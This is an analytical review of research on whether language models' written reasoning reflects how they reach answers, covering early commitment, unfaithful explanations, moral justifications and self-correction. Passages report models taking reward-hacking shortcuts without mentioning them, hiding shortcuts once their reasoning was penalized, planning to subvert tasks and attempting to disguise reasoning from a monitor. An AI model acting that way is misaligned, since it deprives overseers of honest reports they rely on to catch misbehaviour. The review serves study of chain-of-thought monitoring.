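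A user once asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool adjusted the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted the same problem, then reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. On one set of questions, two judging models classified 58 tool calls that steering had induced in Qwen3-4B the same way. They attributed 53 of these calls to invented facts, settings or user intentions.

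These results show that a reasoning model can write a justification for a decision forced on it. But Esakkiraja and colleagues also kept steering the model while it wrote, so they haven't isolated the effect of the early decision either. Nobody knows yet whether the results differ from those for GPT-OSS 20B because of the models, the task or the steering method.

### Large reasoning models on easy and hard questions

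*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The researchers tried to predict each final answer from part of the reasoning with a probe, with forced answering, and with a monitor, a separate language model that read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, that text had indicated. Probes on single tokens failed, so they used one that combines activations from all the text up to that point. They call reasoning performative when the probe or the forced answer predicts the final answer much better than the monitor does.

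On MMLU-Redux, whose multiple-choice questions mostly require recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, well before the monitor. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured the average difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose, where a value near 0 means that they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the evidence that the model reasoned its way to answers on hard questions is weaker for GPT-OSS than for DeepSeek-R1.

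One recall question was about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe assigned over 90% probability to DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction hardly changed.

Reasoning can still correct an answer that the probe predicts with high confidence. On a question about Python, the probe's confidence in one option rose to 90%, but the model then identified the question as being about Python 3, not Python 2, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

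The gap on easy questions exists partly because the monitor's instructions discouraged it from working out the answer itself. The gap shows that the model could already give an answer it hadn't yet stated. That is a problem for anyone who uses the text to tell when the model settled on an answer, but it doesn't show that the reasoning justified a wrong answer.

Boppana and colleagues also looked for visible changes of mind, such as backtracking or sudden realizations. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to recall questions, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. These responses contained 0.020 changes of mind per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. The researchers describe changes of mind as almost exclusive to responses with large internal shifts, but by these figures the less confident responses had only about twice as many per step. Whether the internal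 shift or the visible one tended to come first varied by setting and depended on how the researchers defined a shift.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) gave models mathematics, logic and science problems, excluding those that a model could already answer correctly without reasoning. They forced an answer after every sentence of the reasoning. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which on average came nearer the middle of the reasoning than the end. Gemma 4 often reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%.

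GPT-OSS 20B's answer depended more on the reasoning before the jump than on the reasoning after it. When the researchers altered 20% of the numbers before the jump, the model kept its answer in only 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered numbers after it. The later text often included phrases that suggested the model was rechecking its work, but the probability of the final answer barely changed.

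An ineffective recheck of this kind looks like rationalization, but a good recheck of a right answer, like the nurse's second calculation, wouldn't change anything either. The method also locates the jump by working backward from the final answer, so a recheck that overturned an earlier answer would normally count as part of the reasoning before the jump. Researchers would have to track what happens to wrong answers to find out whether the rechecks work.

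Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, found a similar pattern across nine models. Their internal signal was the probability of the correct answer. In 58% of the mismatches they detected between this signal and the text, the signal had already stabilized while the model went on writing. Because it tracks only the correct answer, it can't show when a model settles on a wrong one.

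### A medical model that settled later

One possible explanation for a model giving good answers with bad reasoning is that it chose the answer first. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on a medical model in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate reasoning written by a stronger DeepSeek model, a procedure called distillation. Accuracy, measured by the most common of 64 answers to each exam question, rose from 74.7% to 84.4%. But the share of reasoning steps that a judging model considered factually wrong also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%.

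If distillation had taught the model to pick an answer and then decorate it with expert-sounding claims, the model should have become surer of its eventual answer before it started to reason. Jiang and colleagues forced an answer before the reasoning and after each step, and tracked the probability of the option that the model finally chose:

| | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
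| Probability before any reasoning | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Lowest probability during the reasoning | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Average step at which the choice became stable | 1.35 | 1.69 |

All three measures changed in the opposite direction from what the answer-first explanation predicts. The distilled model wrote worse reasoning but depended less on an early answer, so factual errors in the reasoning are poor evidence that a model settled on its answer beforehand.

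Jiang and colleagues say this rules out the simple answer-first account, and they are right that the account doesn't explain why the reasoning got worse. But the distilled model may still have favored an answer from the start. With four options, a probability of 0.64 is far above the 0.25 expected from guessing, and the choice became stable on average before the end of the second step, in responses that typically had seven.

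### From an early answer to a rationalized one

One question that Cox and colleagues used is whether "Keeping things clean" is appropriate. Anyone can predict, without looking at the model's activations, that it will say yes. A high AUC on such questions may therefore show only that the questions are easy. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that probes could tell moral from neutral content as early as a model's first layer. This suggests that a probe on moral questions might detect the subject matter rather than a decision. Cox and colleagues think their probes detect general concepts such as "implausible", from which the answer follows.

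Questions that the model gets wrong make a better test, because the model's answer then differs from what a well-informed reader would predict. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, probed Qwen3-8B partway through its reasoning and looked separately at 102 questions it answered incorrectly. The probe's prediction matched the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the right answer only 12% of the time. So the probe was picking up something about the model's own answer, though not before the reasoning began.

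In a different experiment, Han and colleagues found that a probe can pick up the next word rather than the final answer. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and probed it just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. Probes trained to predict the next candidate were right 97% of the time, while probes trained to predict the final answer were right 22% of the time, close to chance. Anyone who reads a candidate from the activations at such a point could easily mistake one the model is about to mention for one it has chosen.

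Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning may produce an answer it hadn't already reached. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly forced two models to answer during 684 pieces of reasoning. Half of the time, the forced answers began to agree with each other within the first tenth of the reasoning. At the point of first agreement, only 27.5% were correct, compared with 85.2% of the answers the models gave when allowed to finish. Two wordings of the demand could also produce different answers from the same unfinished reasoning, which shouldn't happen often if the model had settled on an answer.

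Those figures also limit how much the models could have been rationalizing, if the forced answers count as first verdicts. Further reasoning must have corrected about 80% of the wrong answers to reach 85.2%, even if it spoiled none of the right ones. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logical deduction was 65.4% without reasoning and 89.6% with it, so reasoning must have corrected at least 70% of the wrong answers, and cW, the confirmation rate for wrong verdicts, was at most 30%. Both calculations may overstate how many mistakes reasoning had to correct, because an answer given on demand may not be the model's own first verdict.

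Settling on an early answer doesn't reduce accuracy when that answer is right. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning post-hoc when the model didn't need it to reach its answer. By that definition, even a careful check of a correct answer is post-hoc. The definition suits the paper's purpose of finding out whether people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning, but it doesn't separate rationalization from scrutiny.

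Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, give a small example in which early settling went with being right. They had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write several lines before a yes/no verdict on simple arithmetic, and at each token computed

δ = log P(the model continues with "yes") − log P(the model continues with "no")

The model counted as committed once δ favoured the eventual verdict by at least 2 (a probability of about 88%) and didn't switch sides before the verdict appeared. When the question was whether one sum was larger than another, the model committed an average of 31 tokens before its verdict. In the eight cases where it committed to a wrong verdict, the average was 19 tokens. Eight cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they don't support the idea that early commitment is itself a sign of error.

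An early answer is harmful when it is wrong and survives reasoning that should have overturned it. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes an open-weight model that did this after settling on answers suggested by superficial features of a task. Its reasoning was often sound step by step and mentioned the decisive premise, but the model still gave its first answer. An AUC calculated over all of a model's answers, most of them right, can't show how often this happens.

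## Stated reasons that leave out the real cause

Step 3 of the argument against triggered deliberation is that the written reasons don't show how the first verdict influenced them. If the hospital's slow component wrote "the fast verdict was 'impermissible', so I looked for principles that support it", its check would be worthless, but readers would recognize that.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which stated reasoning reports what actually produced the answer. It is easy to confuse with the question of whether the answer existed before the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, point out that reasoning written after the conclusion can still be faithful, and that reasoning which determines the conclusion can be unfaithful. Suppose the slow component again concludes that the doctor may not tell the patient's sister:

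| | The reasons report the real cause | The reasons leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict settled before the reasoning** | The component settles on "impermissible" on reading that the patient refused, and writes that the refusal decided the matter. | It settles on "impermissible" because the request mentions the hospital's lawyers, and writes about confidentiality. |
| **Verdict reached through the reasoning** | It weighs the sister's risk against the patient's refusal, and writes down what tipped the balance. | It does weigh them, but rates the risk as low because the request mentions that the chief physician hopes for a refusal. It never says so. |

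In the bottom-right case, deleting the reasoning might well change the verdict, so a test that cuts the reasoning short would count it as genuine. But the reasoning would still mislead the reader about why the risk seemed low.

Early answers and unfaithful reasons also seem to occur on different questions. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when their initial beliefs were strong, and were more likely to reason unfaithfully when those beliefs were weak. A trigger that fires on low confidence would tend to select questions where beliefs are weak.

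### People who can't trace their own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passersby picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when the psychologists asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

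Another of their experiments shows how a verdict can produce the reasons people give for it. Participants watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was friendly in one version and cold in the other, but his looks, accent and mannerisms were essentially the same. Most people who saw the friendly version found these features attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group's dislike of him had made the features seem irritating, but they said the features had made them dislike him and denied any effect in the other direction.

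Nisbett and Wilson, like Haidt, think such explanations are plausible theories, not memories. They cite an experiment in which students read a disturbing scene from a novel, with or without a graphic description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no measurable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who read the scene without the description predicted almost the same effect, so those who read it may have relied on the same theory rather than on memory.

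On this account, people explain themselves correctly only when the real cause is noticeable and sounds like a reason. They would therefore be least likely to report the causes that a reviewer of moral verdicts would most want to know about, such as the order of the options or a superior's preference.

The experiments have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stockings study doesn't show that introspection is untrustworthy, because the study asked about the causes of a decision, while introspection is about the process of deciding. Even if that is right, a reviewer needs to know the causes of a decision.

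### Defending a moral view one didn't choose

In the choice-blindness experiments described earlier, people explained choices they had never made. The first experiment used photographs of faces, and participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half the participants rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news. The researchers had glued a slip of paper with some of the statements over reversed versions of them. When a participant turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard, leaving the reversed statements beside the original ratings. Someone who had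 agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that this should be permitted. The experimenter asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of which now meant the opposite of what the person had intended.

Participants corrected, or later claimed to have noticed, 47% of the reversals. Of all participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once, according to three raters who judged transcripts without knowing the original answers. Even among answers at the ends of the scale, 31% of the reversals went unnoticed. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals, although politically active people noticed more when the statements were about current issues than when they were about general principles.

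The arguments people gave for the reversed statements can't have produced their original ratings, since those arguments supported the other side. Some may still have been sincere. A person who sees merit on both sides of the debate over government surveillance can honestly argue for either, and people may have been reporting considerations that had mattered to them but had been outweighed.

The results seem to favour Haidt's view that intuition decides and reasoning follows. But Hall and colleagues point out that if people had strong gut feelings about these issues, the reversed statements should have felt wrong and fewer people should have missed them. They suggest that argument plays a larger part in moral judgment than intuition-based theories allow, even if people argue after the fact. Participants who defend a planted answer may be persuading themselves that it is right.

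### Models that don't mention the hint

To show that a stated explanation omits the real cause, a researcher has to know the real cause. With language models, the researcher can introduce a cause by asking the same question with and without a hint in the prompt. If the answer shifts toward the hinted option, the hint caused the shift, and the researcher can check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it.

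Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2023 with prompts whose worked examples were biased toward a particular answer. The models' answers followed the bias, but their reasoning gave other explanations and didn't mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues extended the work to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to the summary in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026), even Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 routinely wrote reasoning that did not reflect how they had reached their answers. So training a model to reason at length did not by itself make it report what influenced it.

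Lanham and colleagues tested whether the reasoning affected the answer at all. They made a 175-billion-parameter model answer after each sentence of its reasoning. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Larger models also relied less on their reasoning. On seven of eight tasks, reasoning changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answer less often than it changed a 13-billion-parameter model's.

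Lanham and colleagues describe this as larger models being less faithful, but their test mainly measures whether the reasoning affects the answer (the rows of the table above), not whether it describes the real cause (the columns). Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer has more ways to be unfaithful, but it could still describe the cause correctly. They acknowledge that they could not independently observe what the model was doing.

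### Opposite questions with the same answer

Experiments with planted hints don't show how often models hide influences in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested this without hints by asking the same question again with its terms reversed.

Researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere, and correctly answered no. In a separate conversation, they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. The model reasoned that the two places are on different continents, so neither is south of the other in a meaningful sense, and this time wrongly answered no. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99%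 of the time and to the second 63% of the time. Either argument might seem acceptable on its own, but comparing them shows that the model changed its standard.

Arcuschin and colleagues put 4,834 such pairs to 15 models, with ten answers per question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
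- The model leaned toward "yes" or toward "no" on that whole type of question.
- The version it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

By this measure, GPT-4o mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%. The rate was 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens. Raising that budget to 64,000 tokens slightly increased the rate. On some questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer for lack of information when it had the smaller budget, but invented reasons for a yes or a no when it had the larger one.

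Models often kept their answer the same by changing the facts, for instance by giving a film different release dates in two conversations. The models may instead have recalled different facts because the question was reworded, and answered from those facts without rationalizing. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out, but they think rationalization is more likely because the changes consistently favoured the answer the model leaned towards, and because probes could partly detect that leaning before the reasoning began.

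The low rates for the best models are encouraging, but they don't establish that those models' reasons are faithful. A model could answer both versions consistently and still give reasons that leave out what decided its answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never contradicted itself on these pairs, yet in the planted-hint experiments it often left out what had influenced it. The pairs also have factual answers, so a model can distort its reasons only so far before making a checkable mistake, which isn't true of a moral question such as how much weight confidentiality deserves.

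### When a model needs its written reasoning

The best reply to this is that models sometimes need written reasoning to reach an answer. A model can use a planted hint without mentioning it, because the hint gives the answer away. But when a problem is too hard to solve without written steps, the model has to show at least some of its working.

METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, describes a Google DeepMind paper by Emmons and colleagues that supports this reply. In one experiment, a model had to solve a difficult problem in biology, chemistry or physics while making its reasoning appear to be about a different subject. Another model, the monitor, then judged whether the text contained reasoning about a second subject. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to evade the monitor on their own. Emmons and colleagues conclude that a model's reasoning is more faithful when the task requires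 the model to reason.

Lanham and colleagues' results fit this. When they replaced the reasoning with dots, the model lost the benefit of reasoning, so the extra computing time alone wasn't helping it. When another model reworded the reasoning, accuracy stayed about the same, so the benefit didn't depend on information hidden in the exact phrasing. The benefit apparently came from the content that a person could read. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on hard science questions supports the same conclusion, because it closely tracked the model's internal progress toward an answer.

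Incomplete reasoning can also be useful for catching misbehaviour. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that one of its reasoning models commonly wrote out plans to subvert its task. A monitor that read this reasoning caught much more of the misbehaviour than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs. One explanation, from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), is that training usually rewards a reasoning model for its final answer without directly grading the reasoning. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training would have discouraged in the answer, such as an intention to cheat.

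That explanation implies that grading the reasoning would make it less informative, and Google found evidence of this by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

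If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalized run was a single small one and not part of any released model, but the comparison is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less often. Google gives the penalized run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

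Arcuschin and colleagues found that some models used plainly illogical steps to reach correct answers to hard mathematics problems, then presented the result as a proof. When the researchers showed a model the step separately, it recognized the step as illogical. So even on a hard problem, a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it got its answer. Some models may also be able to deliberately control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on CoTControl, a test of this ability.

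Fewer problems also require written reasoning as models improve, so a larger model may be able to answer at once a question that a smaller model has to work through in writing. When Boppana and colleagues tested the DeepSeek-R1 family on recall questions, they could predict the final answer at the start of the reasoning more accurately for the largest model than for the smaller ones.

### What a moral justification tells a reviewer

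Cox and colleagues' results on social acceptability suggested that models often don't need written reasoning to reach a moral verdict. A model can therefore write a moral argument that it didn't need for its verdict. Kasat and colleagues found that models write such arguments in much the same style whatever the question.

Kasat and colleagues used a scale from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who sorted moral reasoning into six stages. People appeal to punishment and self-interest at stages 1 and 2, to social expectations and rules at stages 3 and 4, and to abstract principles such as universal rights at stages 5 and 6. The researchers gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma and one about whether a doctor should tell the truth. Language-model judges then assigned a stage to each of more than 600 responses.

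| Stage | Model responses | Typical human share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4% | about 30% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 and 6 | 86% | about 20% |

The model with the lowest average still scored 5.00. Asking models to answer as a moral philosopher made no statistically significant difference, and the average stage varied by only a third of a point between dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning training has taught models to sound like mature moral reasoners without the development that produces such reasoning in people.

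The researchers also compared the reasons with the models' chosen actions. The two were fairly closely associated overall (a Cramér's V of 0.61, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). But some models regularly gave stage 5 or 6 arguments for choices that the researchers considered more typical of stage 3 or 4. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

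This mismatch is weaker evidence of incoherence than Kasat and colleagues suggest. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and a person at any stage can defend stealing the drug or not stealing it, so the choice itself has no stage that the argument could contradict. Using the same kind of language in every dilemma isn't a fault in itself either, since someone with sound principles would appeal to them each time. Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge that the judges may have favoured this language because their own training rewarded it.

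The study does support a narrower conclusion. If models appeal to universal principles in about 86% of their justifications whether the verdict is right or wrong, those appeals have a likelihood ratio of 1, and a reviewer should ignore them when judging the verdict.

The content of the justification is more useful than its style. An argument can be sound even if it didn't produce the verdict. If the hospital's slow component writes that the sister's disease is treatable and that she has no other way to learn about it, a doctor can check both claims. When the case requires a calculation, such as the sister's chance of having inherited the disease given several relatives' test results, the written steps are more likely to show how the component got its number. The judgment that confidentiality outweighs the harm is much harder to check, because an unmentioned influence could easily have decided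 it without changing the written justification.

If the model's reasoning mentions that the chief physician hopes for a refusal, the reviewer may have grounds to distrust the verdict. But the reviewer learns little if the reasoning leaves this out, because the physician's hope could have influenced the model anyway.

A reviewer can learn more by comparing two justifications, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, than by reading one. The hospital could ask in one conversation whether the doctor may tell the sister, and in another whether the doctor must keep the secret. If the component answers yes both times and its justifications rank preventing harm and confidentiality in opposite orders, then the wording of the question influenced the ranking, though neither justification mentions it.

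## Self-correction without outside feedback

The hospital can compare two justifications only if someone outside the model asks the second question. If nobody does, the model has to find its own mistakes. In *intrinsic self-correction*, a model revises its own answer without new outside information, such as a test result, a document or a person's objection.

Suppose the hospital's slow component works out the sister's chance of having inherited the disease. One faulty copy of a gene, from one parent, is enough to cause it, so the right answer is 50%. The component mistakenly treats it as a disease that requires a faulty copy from each parent, and writes 25%. To correct itself, it has to do three things:

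1. *Notice* that something is wrong with 25%.
2. *Locate* the step where it misclassified the disease.
3. *Repair* that step and recalculate.

If the model detects no mistake, it will confirm 25%. If it detects a mistake but can't locate it, it may change a sound step instead. If it locates the faulty step but repairs it badly, it will replace one wrong number with another. It could also reach 50% without detecting or repairing the mistake, by answering the question again and happening to get it right.

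### Answer keys in the early experiments

By 2023, several groups had reported that models improved a lot when they criticized and rewrote their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) identified a flaw in some of these results. After each attempt, the experimenters had compared the model's answer with the correct one and stopped if the two matched. The model could never replace a right answer with a wrong one, so further attempts could raise its score but not lower it.

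Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without this help. The model answered, reviewed its answer, wrote feedback and answered again, for up to two rounds.

| Model and questions | First answer | Experimenters stop at a right answer | No answer key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
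| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Reviewing answers without the answer key made every result worse. Even the gains with the key required little insight. GPT-3.5 fixed 57% of its mistakes on the common-sense questions, but these have only five options, so a model that crossed out each rejected answer and guessed among the rest would fix half of its mistakes in two attempts.

GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on common-sense questions is the opposite of rationalization, because the model switched away from right answers too easily. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often looked somewhat relevant, and that asking the model to review its answer pushed it toward one of them.

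Huang and colleagues traced another reported success to a weak first prompt. On a constrained writing task, the model had received fuller instructions for the review than for the first attempt. When they put those instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and the review lowered the score to 75.1.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enables models to correct themselves on general tasks. Self-correction worked with reliable external feedback, such as the result of running a program, and after large-scale training. It also worked on a few tasks that were unusually well suited to it, such as questions whose answers break into parts that a model can check separately.

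### Which of the three steps fails

Kamoi and colleagues concluded that models mainly struggle to produce good feedback. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) had already found evidence for this in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 pieces of reasoning that Google's PaLM 2 had written for simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking swapped objects. On four of the five tasks, people with no special expertise marked the first mistake and agreed almost perfectly with one another. Five models then had to name the first wrong step or say there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time.

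Models became more likely to report mistakes in correct reasoning when they examined each step separately and reasoned about it.

To test whether PaLM 2 could repair its reasoning, Tyen and colleagues supplied the location of the mistake. The model discarded its reasoning from that step onward, wrote a different step and carried on. This fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when it restarted from a random step. Supplying the location helped a lot, but most wrong answers stayed wrong.

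All the models in the first test except PaLM 2 were reading another model's reasoning, so the test measured their ability to find mistakes in general. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports a similar weakness in later models, which struggled to locate the mistake in a student's solution even when they had a correct solution to compare it with.

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) found that models can notice a mistake and still fail to fix it. They gave people and five language models the same questions and instructions, then showed them an earlier answer and asked whether they agreed with it. One task was to pick which of four lines of reasoning would lead to a given answer to a mathematics problem. The average person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 83% at first. After reviewing their answers, the average person scored 88% and Claude scored 81.5%.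 The other four models' scores changed by less than 1.5 points, and in a separate test the newer GPT-5.2's score fell from 84.2% to 83.1%.

The models detected many of their mistakes on this task and were 3 to 21 times as likely to revise a wrong answer as a right one. The researchers then told them which answers were wrong, which left three options, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 chose the right option 41% of the time and Claude 37%, but Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large only 17%. Those two scored so far below chance that they must often have kept the rejected answer or favoured another wrong one.

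The human comparison is useful because few other studies have one, but it has limits. The participants were crowdworkers, and the prompt described the earlier answer as another annotator's, even when it was the reader's own. That removes the motive to defend one's own answer, which might matter when people knowingly review themselves. The wording also invited disagreement, which may have led the models to change more answers.

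Someone who checks a division by multiplying back receives no new information but can still discover a mistake, because working out what follows from known facts takes effort. Tao and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that, without new information, a model can't reduce its uncertainty about the right answer by rereading its own work. Their results include one statistically significant gain, although they write that there were none. Claude scored 54.8% on questions about the order of events when it saw its first answer, and 53.0% when it just answered again.

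### What reasoning models do after their first answer

Reasoning models often review their answers without being asked, writing something like "let me double-check" first. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what these reviews achieve. They collected 3,427 outputs from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked every line that stated a candidate answer. People checked 426 of the marked answers and accepted 94%.

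Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

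Since most first answers were right, the more informative figure is how many wrong ones survived, which the accuracy before and after reflection partly reveals:

| Model | First answers right | Final answers right | Net share of wrong answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% |

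Across all eight models, the net share was between 7% and 19%. The models corrected at least this share of their wrong answers, and more if they also spoiled some right ones. For instance, if Qwen3-8B spoiled 2% of its right answers, it must have corrected 27% of its wrong ones. So at most 81% to 93% of wrong first answers stayed wrong, depending on the model. Self-correction was a weak check, though it probably did more than approve every first answer.

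The models also didn't concentrate their reviews on the problems they were most likely to get wrong. Qwen3-8B gave an average of 6.9 candidate answers per problem on the easiest set and 3.7 on a much harder exam.

However, Qwen3-8B wrote about 7,900 tokens on average before stating its first candidate answer, so that answer wasn't a fast verdict. The model may have already abandoned several approaches by then. Long reasoning had failed to prevent the mistakes that remained, so they were probably harder to catch than the mistakes in a quick answer.

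Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, compared the first complete solution in a chain of thought with the solutions that followed. By their figures, when the first solution was wrong, later ones were also wrong 92% to 99% of the time. The paper reports this rate as about 75% to 83%, but its calculation includes cases where the first solution was right and later ones were wrong.

They also found that later solutions went from right to wrong more often than the reverse, whereas Kang and colleagues found small net gains, including 2.9 points for Qwen3-8B on the same 2025 mathematics exam. The difference may come from what each group measured, since a model can write a worse second solution and still submit the answer from its first.

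In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues used inserted prompts to tell Qwen3-8B that its earlier reasoning contained a mistake. They call a correction "true" if the model found and fixed the mistake, and "fake" if it changed the wording but kept reasoning from the same mistake. During the first solution, 67.1% of its responses were true corrections and 32.4% were fake. In later solutions, 64.2% were fake corrections and 31.1% were refusals to correct the mistake, leaving about 5% true corrections.

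A fake correction is close to rationalization, because the text reads like a review but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Tyen and colleagues removed PaLM 2's mistake and everything after it before the model tried again, whereas Qwen3-8B still had the mistake in its text, along with all the reasoning it had built on it.

### Problems that let a model check itself

Models are much better at catching their own mistakes when an answer is easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* compares several tasks across five models. One is satisfiability (SAT), where a model must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. Another uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The ranges below cover the five models.

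| | SAT | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers that stayed wrong | 0% to 50% | 81% to 90% |
| Right first answers that became wrong | 0% to 6% | 27% to 77% |

On SAT, Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0% with no outside information, which is strong evidence against the claim that rereading can't help.

Accuracy also rose slightly for every model on Humanity's Last Exam, but the reason seems different. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11.0% to 13.5%. It lost 8.5 of its original 11 percentage points and gained 11 on questions it first got wrong. A model that answered again at random would also lose most of its few right answers and correct some of its many wrong ones, so a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that a model checked its answers.

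Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models on reading comprehension, school mathematics and questions about cause and effect. Accuracy fell after models reviewed their own answers in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. In the six combinations for which Zhang lists how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, between 52% and 79% of wrong answers stayed wrong.

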